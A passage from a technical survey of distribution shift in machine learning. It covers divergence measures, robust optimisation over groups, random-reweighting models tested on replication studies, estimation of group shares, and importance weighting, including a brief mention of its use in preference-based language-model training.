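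*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) treats the gap between the restricted and full values as an approximation error. That is right for its purpose, which is to estimate the full divergence with a limited class of neural networks. Bruns-Smith and colleagues instead see the gap as an advantage and use it to argue for balancing weights, which make the weighted training averages of the chosen functions match their averages in use. In the example, weights that raise the average age by one year would be enough.

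### New groups and change within groups

The reweighting model excludes both of these cases, and the measures differ most over them.

Total variation, unlike KL(q‖p) and chi-squared, stays finite when a new group appears, but it treats a new scanner that produces almost the same images as the old one no differently from a scanner that produces noise. Wasserstein distance is larger for the scanner that produces noise. If the new group supplies 10% of the data and lies at least d from every training case, the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.1d. A small distance therefore means that most cases in the new group resemble training cases, though the model handles them well only if its loss changes gradually as the input changes.

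Change within groups needs its own limit. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) sets a separate divergence limit for each group to bound a model's unfairness after a shift, for example the gap between the rates at which it approves two groups of applicants. The paper's definition of unfairness does not depend on the groups' sizes, so a change in the mix of groups alone has no effect on it. Average risk depends on both the mix and change within groups, and the decomposition of KL for merged groups also separates the two.

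### Free weights, with a small ball inside each group

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (October 2025) combines both kinds of change in one training method. The adversary may choose any group weights, as in Group DRO, and may also move the cases within each group a short distance. An f-divergence such as KL or chi-squared cannot represent these movements, because a ball around a finite sample then contains only reweightings of the cases already in it.

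The limit on movement is a strict form of Wasserstein distance, which caps how far each case may move at a radius ε_g instead of capping the average. Distance is measured between representations in the network's last hidden layer, where similar pictures should lie close together. No case may change its label. For a group of n_g examples, the radius is ε_g = ε/√n_g, because a smaller sample represents its group less reliably. In the Waterbirds dataset, the group of 56 waterbirds on land therefore gets a radius eight times that of a group with 3,584 pictures.

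At each training step, the algorithm picks a group at random and draws a case from it. It nudges the case's representation in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if it has gone further than ε_g. It then updates the group's weight as Group DRO does, and adjusts the network. The procedure minimises an upper bound on the true worst case, because a nudged representation may not correspond to any real picture.

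The method's developers tested it by making the rarest group's images differ between training and testing. In CMNIST, a set of digits in misleading colours, they rotated that group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the group contained only waterfowl in training and only seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in the test images. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

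| Data set | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, changed | Hierarchical, original | Hierarchical, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds, with mislabelled species corrected | 94.1 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

Group DRO lost almost 30 points on CelebA when the blond men wore glasses, even though the defined groups stayed the same. This shows how much the second assumption of the mixture model can matter. The hierarchical method recovered 12 of those points, much more than the variation between its three runs, but lowered average accuracy by about one point. Its gain on CMNIST is less certain because Group DRO's results there had a standard deviation of 8 points. On the original data, the two methods perform almost equally well. The hierarchical method still loses 18 points on CelebA, and its set contains no entirely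 new groups.

### Limiting a shift by what could cause it

All these sets limit how far the data may shift but let the adversary choose how it shifts. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object that the resulting worst case can be absurd. In their example, a hospital changes its policy on laboratory tests, and the worst 20% of patients of each kind corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

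For example, suppose doctors test 20% of healthy patients and 80% of sick ones. An adversary who may pick any fifth of each group can pick the healthy patients who were tested and the sick patients who were not, which completely reverses the testing policy in the new population.

Thams and colleagues instead model the probability that a patient with a given age and disease status gets a test, and let a few parameters change it. One parameter could shift the log-odds of testing for all healthy patients and another for all sick ones. If each shift is at most 1, the testing rate can rise from 20% to about 40% among the healthy and fall from 80% to about 60% among the sick. A doctor can judge whether such a change is plausible, which is hard to do for a KL limit of 0.5.

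The objection applies more to a badly chosen size than to sub-populations themselves. With α = 0.5 instead of 0.2, the worst half of each kind of patient gives nearly the same rates, 40% and 60%. The parameters also have an absurd worst case if nothing limits them. Their advantage is that people who know the hospital can set the limits and decide which probabilities may change. That choice requires some causal knowledge. If one models a change in testing given disease alone and holds everything else fixed given testing and disease, the calculation can alter the patients' ages, which no testing policy could do.

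Every such shift is still a reweighting of the training data, so parametric sets can't represent new groups. Their worst case is also hard to find, because the risk can have several peaks as the parameters vary and large weights make the estimates noisy. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the risk by a quadratic function near the training distribution. For a uniform change in testing, the function's slope is the average covariance between the loss and testing among patients of the same age and disease status. When the task was to classify gender from images, this approximation found shifts that were more damaging than those found by a direct search over weights, and it took far less time. It is reliable only for small shifts.

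### How far can clusters move?

Methods that infer groups often cluster the training data, and those clusters may stop making sense as their members change. In *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?*, Bayati, Salapaka and Talebi (November 2026) calculate how large a change it would take for this to happen. In their setting, each cluster keeps its share of the population while its members move, which is the opposite of reweighting.

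One first chooses a resolution T. A cluster should split once its variance in some direction reaches T/2, and two clusters should merge once the variance of their combined members is at most T/2 in every direction. If members may move in any direction, the smallest root-mean-square movement that splits a cluster is

√(T/2) − (the cluster's largest standard deviation in any direction).

At T = 0.1, a cluster whose largest standard deviation is 0.20 splits after a movement of 0.024. We multiply this by the square root of the cluster's share of the population to express it as a movement of the whole population, which gives 0.006 for a cluster with a fifteenth of the population. The certificate is the smallest such value over all the splits and merges of interest, and any smaller movement is safe. Rare clusters tend to determine the certificate, because moving their few members moves the whole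 population only slightly.

As with parametric sets, the user can rule out implausible shifts, in this case by allowing points to move only in certain directions. Bayati and colleagues show that the problem can still be solved exactly by semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation. They tested the method on standard datasets of 5,000 points in 15 clusters, scaled so that the typical distance from the centre is 1. For the dataset with the best-separated clusters, the certificate was 0.012 if points could move freely and 0.023 if they could move only horizontally, since the two clusters closest to merging lay one above the other. For the dataset with the most overlap, the certificate was 0.007. On 1,024 points in 64 dimensions, the certificate fell only from 0.054 to 0.051 as the number of permitted directions rose from 10 to 64.

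These figures describe the smallest harmful movement, which may not be a likely one. They also don't cover changes in the mix of sub-populations, which can alter the combined variance of two clusters even if no member of either cluster moves.

### Matching measures to shifts

| Kind of shift | Suitable measure or set | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Known groups change their shares, and rare ones may grow a lot | KL, chi-squared or a cap on group weights | Accurate risks for every group |
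| Shares move between groups that resemble each other | Wasserstein distance or MMD | A meaningful distance or kernel, and a loss that varies smoothly |
| Cases change slightly, as with a new scanner | Wasserstein distance | A limit on how fast the loss changes |
| A new group appears, unlike any other | Total variation | Assuming the highest loss for the new group |
| A new group appears, similar to known ones | Wasserstein distance | A limit on how fast the loss changes |
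| Inputs change and no new labels exist | HΔH-divergence or discrepancy | Some model in the class that does well before and after |
| Answers change for the same inputs | Labelled discrepancy | Labels from actual use |
| Old and new inputs do not overlap | Tailored chi-squared | A function class that contains the loss |
| Groups change in both share and content | Hierarchical set | Group labels and a meaningful distance |
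| One known practice changes, such as testing | Parametric robustness set | A correct model of that practice |
| Members of clusters move while shares stay fixed | Transport certificate | A suitable resolution and the right directions |

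## What if the reweighting is random instead of worst-case?

A shift reaches the worst-case bound only when the weights rise exactly where the loss is high, and few real shifts follow that pattern. When two laboratories run the same experiment, their participants differ through many small accidents, such as who saw the advertisement. There is little reason to expect these accidents to line up with the errors of one particular model. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, therefore treat the new weights as random. They do so partly because the strength of a random shift can be estimated from data, whereas a worst-case analysis needs a limit on the size of the shift, which people rarely know.

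### Cutting the population into pieces

We divide the training population into M equally likely pieces. For each piece m, we draw a positive random number W_m, independently and from the same distribution, and multiply the piece's probability by it. We then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, which gives piece m the weight w_m = W_m/W̄, where W̄ is the average of the M random numbers.

Random reweighting is the mixture model with a very large number of tiny groups and random shares. Each group consists of whole cases, x and y together, so reweighting the groups changes the relation of y to x as well as the distribution of x.

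Let f be any quantity, such as a model's loss, with average f_m in piece m and f̄ overall. The shift changes its average by

(1/M) × sum of (W_m/W̄)(f_m − f̄).

For large M, W̄ is close to the expected value E[W]. The deviations f_m − f̄ add up to zero, so the change is zero on average. Its variance is approximately δ_M² × Var(f), with

δ_M² = Var(W)/(M × E[W]²),

once the pieces are so small that f hardly varies inside them. (This δ_M measures the strength of a random shift and is not the radius δ of a divergence ball.) Because the change is a sum of many small independent terms, it is also roughly normal.

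The same δ_M² scales the variance of the average of every f. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that this holds under some regularity conditions if the random shift is symmetric, meaning that it favours no part of the population in advance.

### The central limit theorem

Usually we see samples, which add noise of their own. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, state the theorem for randomised experiments. Participants have observed characteristics X, such as age and political ideology, and unobserved ones U. The experimenters assign the treatment at random, with the same probability at both sites, so the shift reweights only pieces of (X, U). Take n_P participants from the source site and n_Q from the target site, and let M grow in proportion to both. For any quantity ψ, the difference between the two sample means is then approximately normal, with mean zero and variance

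(1/n_P + 1/n_Q) × Var(ψ) + δ_M² × Var(E[ψ | X, U]).

The terms with 1/n_P and 1/n_Q are the usual sampling noise at the two sites, and larger samples shrink them. The last term comes from the shift, and more data from the same two sites does not reduce it. It contains only the variance of ψ that remains after averaging over the treatment, because the shift changes who takes part but not how treatment is assigned. For example, if a treatment adds the same amount to everybody's score, reweighting the participants cannot change its effect.

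### How much smaller than the worst case?

Pearson chi-squared is the variance of the weights, which for large M is close to Var(W)/E[W]², so δ_M² is roughly chi-squared divided by M. If chi-squared is 0.25, M = 400 pieces, and a quantity has a standard deviation of 1, the worst-case shift can move the quantity's average by √0.25 = 0.5. A random shift of the same size typically moves it by √(0.25/400) = 0.025, a twentieth as much, in either direction.

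Random and worst-case shifts differ in how strongly the weights correlate with the quantity. The correlation is 1 in the worst case and typically about 1/√M in a random shift. In the cow and camel shift, the weights had a correlation of 0.95 with the group risks, much higher than a random shift would typically produce.

Chi-squared alone is therefore not enough to estimate the expected harm from a random shift. With 25 pieces the typical change would be 0.1, and with 10,000 it would be 0.005. M is a modeling device that nobody observes, but we can calculate the change in any average from δ_M alone.

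Even a small random shift matters once samples are large. In the next table, δ_M stays at 0.025 and the source sample's mean is the estimate of the target population's mean. The third column gives the number of target cases that would be as informative as the source sample, and the last shows how often an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which ignores the shift, contains the target mean.

| Source cases | Typical error | Equivalent target cases | Actual coverage |
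|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.056 | 320 | 92% |
| 1,600 | 0.035 | 800 | 83% |
| 40,000 | 0.025 | 1,538 | 30% |

However many source cases we collect, they are never worth more than 1/δ_M² = 1,600 cases from the target.

The constant in the theorem needs a correction. Jin and colleagues print δ_M² as E[W²]/E[W]² divided by M, but E[W²] should be Var(W), as in the original lemma of Jeong and Rothenhäusler. If W always equals 2, rescaling gives every piece its old share back, so nothing has shifted. The printed formula still gives 1/M, while the derivation above gives zero. In the earlier example, the printed constant would raise the typical change from 0.025 to 0.056. The error doesn't affect the empirical results of Jin and colleagues, who estimate the strength of each shift from the data and never use W.

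### What a random shift does to groups

A chi-squared value computed from a few groups captures very little of a random shift. Group k's share typically changes by δ_M × √(p_k(1 − p_k)), so the value for K groups averages (K − 1) × δ_M². With four groups and the numbers above, that average is 0.0019, while the full value is 0.25.

Most of the shift happens inside the groups. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, show that the average outcome in a group defined by its inputs typically moves by

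δ_M × (standard deviation of the outcome in the group)/√p_k.

For a standard deviation of 1, this is 0.035 in a group with half of the data and 0.25 in a group with 1%. If shifts are of this kind, the mixture model's assumption that nothing changes within a group is least accurate for rare groups, whose risks are already hard to estimate.

### The replication studies

Jin and colleagues tested whether real shifts behave like this, using data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested 10 hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 populations. The project's leader had invited laboratories whose participants were expected to show the original effect. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites volunteered to repeat well-known experiments, such as one on whether people choose differently when a question is worded in terms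 of losses instead of gains. Together the projects supplied 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

For every hypothesis and every pair of sites, Jin and colleagues took all the data from one site but only the participants' characteristics from the other. They then computed a 95% prediction interval for the second site's result and checked whether it contained the actual result.

Intervals that assumed no shift contained the target value too rarely, and so did intervals that adjusted for the observed characteristics, including age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Jin and colleagues tried two standard adjustments: entropy balancing, which reweights the source participants until their average characteristics match the target's, and a method that combines reweighting with a model of the outcome. Some of the adjusted intervals did even worse than the unadjusted ones, because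 they understated the remaining uncertainty, and the adjustment often brought the estimate no closer to the target. An earlier analysis of welfare-to-work experiments, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that differences in covariates explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

This is strong evidence against relying on covariate shift, even where researchers try hard to keep everything the same.

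### Two standardised measures

The observed characteristics may still show how large the unobserved shift is. To test this, Jin and colleagues needed comparable measures of both.

In an experiment where half the participants receive the treatment, let φ be 2Y for a treated participant with outcome Y and −2Y for an untreated one. The average of φ is the treatment effect. Let φ_P(X) be the average of φ at the source site among people with characteristics X. The difference between the effects at the two sites is then

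(E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)]) + E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)],

where P is the source and Q the target. Adjusting for covariates deals with the first part. The second part, the conditional shift, is what the covariate shift assumption sets to zero. The two measures are

conditional shift = E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)] / (standard deviation of φ − φ_P(X) at the source)

covariate shift = √(average over the covariates of (change in mean)²/(variance at the source)),

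after a transformation that makes the covariates uncorrelated.

One reason to standardise is that the raw parts mix the strength of a shift with the sensitivity of the outcome. If a laboratory scored answers out of 100 instead of 10, the raw conditional shift would be ten times as large for the same people. The other reason is numerical stability. In social science, covariates often predict effects so poorly that the standard deviation of φ_P(X) is close to zero. Dividing the first part of the decomposition by it, by analogy with the conditional measure, would therefore give an erratic ratio. Measuring the change in the covariates themselves avoids this problem, and loses nothing under the random model because the shift is equally strong in every direction. When Jin and colleagues tried measures without these features, either the relation between the two kinds of shift disappeared or the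 resulting intervals became much wider.

With standardised measures, the covariate shift was larger than the conditional shift for most pairs of sites. Earlier researchers had concluded that the conditional shift, the unobserved part, was larger. Pairs with one site in the United States and one elsewhere had larger shifts than pairs within the United States, usually on both measures.

### Prediction intervals from the bound

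The bound gives an interval centered on the covariate-adjusted estimate that extends on either side by the covariate shift times the standard deviation of φ − φ_P(X). If the covariate shift is 0.1 and that standard deviation is 2, the interval extends 0.2 on either side. We can compute it before measuring any outcomes at the target site.

These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses, which the random model only partly explains. Under that model, the conditional measure tends to be smaller because the shift does not affect the treatment assignment, which contributes some of the variance in φ. But with many covariates, the covariate measure approaches one standard deviation of the random discrepancy. If the conditional measure had the same spread, it would stay within the bound only 68% of the time. Coverage near 95% may therefore not carry over to other experiments. To target a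 chosen confidence level, Jin and colleagues suggest multiplying the usual normal limits by a constant such as 0.75, which at 95% makes the interval about 1.5 times as wide.

They also computed worst-case intervals, which allow any conditional shift within a KL limit. They set this limit at the 99th percentile of the divergences estimated across all pairs of sites. Estimating those divergences requires outcome data that a real user would not have. The worst-case intervals covered the results but were much wider.

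The comparison shows how pessimistic a worst case can be, but it isn't quite a test of random against adversarial weights. The worst-case method used the same KL limit for every pair of sites, taken from nearly the most extreme pair, while the random-weight method adjusted its width to each pair. The gap might have been smaller if the worst-case limit had also adapted to the covariates.

When data on other hypotheses from the same sites were available to set the width of the intervals, coverage stayed close to 95%. The intervals were also nearly as short as those of an ideal method that knew the size of the conditional shifts.

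### Where the random model should fail

Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to settings where researchers try to keep conditions the same and differences arise by accident. The model doesn't apply when one site deliberately recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. If researchers change the experimental materials, they may no longer be measuring the same quantity. If they fix the covariates, so that every site has the same mix of ages and incomes, the covariate shift is zero by design and gives no information about the unobserved shift. Jin and colleagues say that a worst-case analysis may then be necessary.

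They did test one data set outside these limits, with four hypotheses and 13 panels of participants that researchers had chosen to be different. The covariate measure still bounded the conditional one for most pairs, but by a much larger margin, so the intervals were wider than necessary. The margin was probably larger because the researchers diversified the characteristics they could see. This added to the covariate shift, whereas accidental differences affect observed and unobserved characteristics alike.

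Selection mainly on unrecorded variables would be more dangerous. If patients move to a specialist hospital because of symptoms that nobody records, the unobserved shift can be large while age and sex hardly change.

### Shifts over time

When there are several shifted data sets, their random weights may be correlated. Jeong and Rothenhäusler found signs of this in measurements of gene activity in 44 human tissues. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they computed how strongly the two genes' activity varied together in each tissue. The values in one tissue predicted those in another well for one pair of tissues (R² = 0.71) but hardly at all for another pair (R² = 0.02). Correlated weights would produce this pattern, because they make all averages move together to the same degree.

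Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, apply the idea to data that arrive in successive periods. Each piece's weight now follows a time series, and the question is how much each past period should count in training a model for the next one. The best shares β_k minimise

E[(W_next − sum of β_k W_k)²] + sum of β_k² × (M/n_k),

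where n_k is the number of cases in period k. The first part favours periods that resemble the next one, and the second penalises reliance on small samples.

Several common ways of weighting past data are special cases. If sampling noise dominates, the best choice is to pool all the data equally. If the shift dominates and each period's sub-population weights depend directly only on those of the period before, the latest period's data gets most of the weight when that dependence is strong, and the rest is spread evenly over earlier periods. With a dependence of 0.7 and 30 past periods, the latest gets about 71% of the weight and each of the others gets 1%. A slightly more complex time-series model gives weights that decay exponentially with age. Jeong and colleagues report better predictions than with standard weightings for stock market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides. On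 a benchmark of yearbook portraits from different years, using their weights for fine-tuning improved a range of existing methods.

### Choosing data before collecting it

If we can estimate the strength of the shift from the covariates, we can also use them to help decide which data to buy. In *Data quality or data quantity?*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025) define a data usefulness coefficient between 0 and 1. It is the expected fraction by which a new data set would reduce a model's excess risk, which is its risk minus that of the best possible model for the target. We can estimate the coefficient from covariates alone.

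Suppose we have n_1 cases from the target population and can add n_2 cases from another source. Their general formula then simplifies to

usefulness = (1/n_1)/(1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + δ²),

where δ² is the strength of the random shift between source and target. With 400 target cases and δ² = 1/1,600, adding 1,600 cases would cut the excess risk by two thirds, and adding an unlimited number would cut it by 80%. A cheap source is therefore worth using at first, but its benefit levels off, and a source four times as expensive and closer to the target can then be the better buy.

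A source's usefulness also depends on the data already in hand. A source that resembles the target adds little if it differs from the existing data in the wrong direction.

A later paper by Zhang and Rothenhäusler, *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026), considers a target that publishes only group averages. For example, a retailer might have detailed sales records from one shop and only summary reports from the others. Their method takes a model trained on the first shop and makes a single adjustment towards the reported averages, which is larger when the estimated shift is stronger. In data from ten shops, the standardised differences between shops were roughly normally distributed but more spread out than sampling noise would explain, as the random model predicts. The method also predicted demand better than the unadjusted model.

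### Systematic and random shifts together

Most moves to a new setting probably involve both systematic and random shift. A hospital may specialise in older patients, which is systematic, while its referrals also vary in unplanned ways. In *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) write the weight of a case as the product of a fixed function of a few covariates, such as age, and the random factor W_m/W̄.

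The two factors call for different treatment. Reweighting corrects the systematic part. Applied to the random part, it fits the weights to accidents in the covariates, which makes the estimate noisier and leaves the accidental change in outcomes untouched. For a purely random shift, Jin and Rothenhäusler instead average a model's predictions over both sites' covariates, giving the source site the share

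(1/n_t)/(1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t),

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target cases. With 1,600 source cases, 800 target cases and δ² = 1/1,600, the two sites count equally. The source's share falls as the shift gets stronger. They prove that the resulting estimate has no more variance than one from weights that balance the covariates exactly, even when the outcome model is correct.

For mixed shifts, the method first has to identify which covariates shifted systematically. A systematic shift moves a covariate's mean by a fixed amount, while a random shift moves it by about as much as δ² and the sample sizes imply. A covariate whose mean has moved much further than that is probably part of the systematic shift. The theory assumes that the user knows which covariates these are, so the guarantees don't cover errors in identifying them. In simulations, such errors made little difference.

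On the Pipeline data, the pooled estimate had more reliable intervals than a standard estimator that combines reweighting with an outcome model, and its typical error was up to 40% lower for one hypothesis. On the deliberately varied panels, the intervals had at least 95% coverage for every target panel.

The hardest test was to predict the share of people in one American state who earn over $50,000 from data on another state. The new methods again had smaller errors than reweighting, but their intervals still missed the true share too often for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. The samples were large, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the shift, and sampling noise did little to mask an error in δ². Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that incomes may shift more between states than the covariates do, which would violate the assumption that the same δ² applies to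 both. They propose a sensitivity analysis that uses a larger δ² for the outcome.

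## How is the size of a shift estimated, and how large a shift should one plan for?

Computing any divergence between p and q requires q, the sub-population shares in the data in use. One has to estimate these shares from a sample, and often has to plan for a shift before any such sample exists.

### Counting visible groups

If every case is labeled with its group, we can estimate the share of group k as n_k/n, where n_k is the number of the n sampled cases in that group. This estimate is right on average. But a divergence computed from the estimated shares is too large on average, because sampling noise moves them away from p even when nothing has changed, and a move in any direction makes the divergence positive.

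For chi-squared the bias is easy to calculate. With no shift, the estimated share of group k has variance p_k(1 − p_k)/n. Dividing by p_k and adding up over the groups gives

average estimated chi-squared with no shift = (K − 1)/n.

With 100 groups and 500 cases, the bias is about 0.2. Someone who put that figure into the variance bound would prepare for a rise in risk of up to 0.44 standard deviations, even though there had been no shift. If p is itself estimated from m training cases, the bias is roughly (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

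Other smooth divergences have the same problem. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) gives the general rule that, with no shift, 2n/φ''(1) times the estimated divergence approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean is K − 1, so the bias of KL is about half that of Pearson chi-squared, or 0.1 here. If the 100 groups were equally common, total variation would average about 0.17, and KL(p‖q) would be infinite for about half of all samples because they would miss at least one group.

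The same rule can be used to test for a shift. If there is no shift, the estimated chi-squared with 100 groups and 500 cases exceeds 0.25 in about 5% of samples, so a value of 0.22 is no evidence of a shift. We can also remove the bias by subtracting the estimated noise, which for group k is its estimated share times one minus that share, divided by (n − 1)p_k. The corrected estimate is right on average with or without a shift, though it is sometimes negative.

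In the cow and camel example, the bias with 500 cases is only 0.017, compared with a true chi-squared of 1.78. The bias matters when there are many groups and the shift is small, which is another disadvantage of splitting groups finely.

### Recovering the shares of hidden groups

Data in use often arrive without group labels, but a classifier can predict them. The classifier in the earlier example correctly labels 80% of both rare and common pictures, and it labelled 50% of the pictures in use as rare. If the true rare share is q, it labels a fraction 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) as rare. Setting this equal to 0.50 gives q = (0.50 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.50, which is the true share. In training, it labelled 26% of the pictures as rare, and the same calculation gives the true share of 10%.

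With more groups, the error rates form a confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a case from group j receives label i. The label frequencies equal this matrix times q, so multiplying the frequencies by the matrix's inverse recovers q. Lipton and colleagues use this method, estimating the error rates from held-out training data.

A weak classifier makes the estimate unstable. The calculation above divides any sampling error in the label frequencies by 0.60. With a classifier that is right only 55% of the time, it would divide by 0.10, so an error of two percentage points in the frequencies would become an error of 20 points in the estimated share.

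The main alternative, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002, uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. It is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing each case's group and updating the shares:

1. Start with the training shares as the current guess for q.
2. For each case in use, multiply the classifier's probability for each group by the current q_k/p_k, then rescale the results to sum to 1.
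3. Set each q_k to the average of these adjusted probabilities over all the cases, and return to step 2.

Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 30% chance of belonging to a rare group, when rare groups made up 10% of the training data. If the current guess is that they now make up 50%, step 2 raises this chance to 79%. No round makes the observed inputs less probable under the estimated shares, so the algorithm moves towards the maximum-likelihood estimate. Using only the classifier's two labels, the estimated rare share in the example rises from 10% to 17%, 25% and 32% in the first three rounds and eventually settles at 50%, which matches the estimate from the confusion matrix. Graded probabilities contain more information than labels, but they need to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases with a predicted chance of 30% belong to the group.

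Both methods assume label shift, with the groups as the labels. They also need the groups' input distributions to be linearly independent, so that no two mixes of groups produce the same distribution of inputs. Finally, the groups must be the ones whose shares change. In the running example the share of cows stays the same, so the classifier has to recognise combinations of animal and background.

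### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Real data include cases that belong to none of the groups. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, shows how far such cases can mislead maximum likelihood. Suppose a fraction ε of the data in use comes from some other distribution, and the classifier's probabilities are correct for the training data. With high probability, the squared error of the estimated shares is then at most a constant times

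ε + K log(n/K)/n,

apart from a small term for the confidence level. The error here is the sum of the absolute errors in the shares, and the constant depends on how distinct the groups are. An earlier guarantee by Dussap and colleagues covered only a specific kind of contamination, whereas this one depends on its amount alone.

With four groups and 1,000 cases, the second term is about 0.022, so contamination well below 2% hardly changes the bound. With 100,000 cases, the term is 0.0004, and even a little contamination matters more than sampling noise. The bound is probably pessimistic for small amounts of contamination, because it allows the error to grow with the square root of ε. In the two-label example, if strange cases made up 1% of the data, they would change the estimated share by less than two percentage points.

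Errors in the classifier's probabilities can distort the estimate more. Lecestre's bound multiplies their effect by the largest ratio of a group's new share to its old share, which is 5 in the example. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to these errors when a rare group has become much more common.

If nobody has defined the groups, one can fit the weights directly. In *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) make the logarithm of a case's weight a linear function of chosen features, with a separate function for each class. They choose the functions so that the reweighted training inputs match the new, unlabelled inputs as closely as possible in KL divergence. The method allows the relation between inputs and answers to change, but this flexibility means that different sets of weights may match the inputs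 equally well. For example, if the inputs of each class can move, one may not be able to tell from the new inputs alone which class moved where. Maity and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if every class has some inputs that no other class shares and that vary enough in the chosen features.

### Imperfect groups

*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) lets users describe the groups with short rules called slicing functions, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". To estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled new data, the method compares how often the rules apply in that data and in labelled validation data, then uses the differences to reweight the validation data. Users can also specify how often they expect each rule to be wrong. The method assumes covariate shift.

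With accurate slices, the method works as the mixture model predicts. In one test, a network classified photographs of celebrities as men or women, with 97.5% accuracy on sharp images and 91% on blurry ones. The share of blurry images rose from 1% to 30%. With blur as the only slice, the method's estimate of the new accuracy was off by 0.16 percentage points on average, while the unadjusted accuracy was off by 1.74.

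Language tasks were harder. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the new data covered many more kinds of writing. The slices here were based on each model's predictions and their uncertainty. Across eight models, the estimate was off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 6.2 without adjustment and 5.5 for the best competing method.

A further test on the same kind of task shows how much the estimate's error depends on the choice of slices. The new data consisted of deceptive examples in which both sentences share most of their words, and the validation data included 1% of these examples. With one slice for shared words, the average error was 16.9 points, and someone without labels for the new data could not have known that the estimate was so poor. Adding slices for sentence structure, likely answers and model uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points.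 A final slice, built from a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones, reduced it to 0.6.

### The cost of correcting for a known shift

Suppose we know the weights exactly but have labels only for n cases from the training distribution. We can estimate the model's risk in use by counting each case w_k times, a method called importance weighting. The estimate is right on average, but it relies heavily on a few cases.

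If every case's loss has variance s², a weighted average of n losses has variance s² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of their sum. The weights average 1 and their squares average 1 + chi-squared, so for large n the variance is about s²(1 + chi-squared)/n. The weighted sample is therefore as informative as an ordinary one of size

effective sample size ≈ n/(1 + chi-squared).

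In the running example, the effective size is n/2.78, or 36% of n, so 2,000 labelled training cases count as about 720. If all the data in use were camels on grass, chi-squared would be 19 and the effective size would be 5% of n, which matches the share of training cases that are camels on grass, the only ones that would then count.

The formula slightly overstates how useful the training cases are here. The cases with large weights come from the rare groups, whose error rates are near one half, so their losses vary more than those of the common groups. Using the actual group risks, 2,000 training cases are about as useful as 575 labelled cases from the data in use, and the estimated risk of 0.2125 would have a standard error of 0.017. If labels from actual use are affordable, a few hundred of them can replace thousands of old ones, and they also reveal changes within groups.

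Reweighting loses more precision when each case has its own weight. Chen and colleagues cite an example where both distributions are normal and the variance of the weights is infinite. Using a few groups instead usually reduces the loss, because merging cases never raises chi-squared, but it biases the estimate if risks and weights both vary within the merged groups.

Clipping the weights involves a similar trade-off. Reducing the weight of 5 to 3 and rescaling raises the effective sample size from 36% to 54% of n, but lowers the estimated risk from 0.2125 to 0.178.

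Researchers now also use importance weights to train language models on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, multiply each pair's loss by a weight, which they estimate by comparing the training pairs with a small validation set from the setting where people will use the model. Their conference poster reports a win rate about 4% higher overall than with standard DPO. The gain was smaller when the target was Indian cultural preferences and the training data mixed them with American ones, and performance fell as the shifts became more severe. The shifts were simulated, so the result is little evidence of how user preferences drift in practice.

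*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses weights for a different purpose, to correct for the distance between the model in training and its starting point. It clips them at a maximum value to avoid high variance.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Once some labelled data from actual use are available, we can ask how much of a fall in performance came from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in the outcomes given the inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, answer this by introducing an artificial distribution of inputs, S, concentrated on inputs that are common both in training and in use. They add up three changes:

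1. Move from the training inputs to S, keeping the old relation between inputs and outcomes.
2. Stay on S and switch to the new relation.
3. Move from S to the new inputs, keeping the new relation.

Going through S is necessary because the old and new relations can be compared only on inputs that occur in both data sets. To estimate the steps, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and give more weight to the inputs it classifies with less certainty. Unlike ordinary importance weights, these weights have an upper limit.

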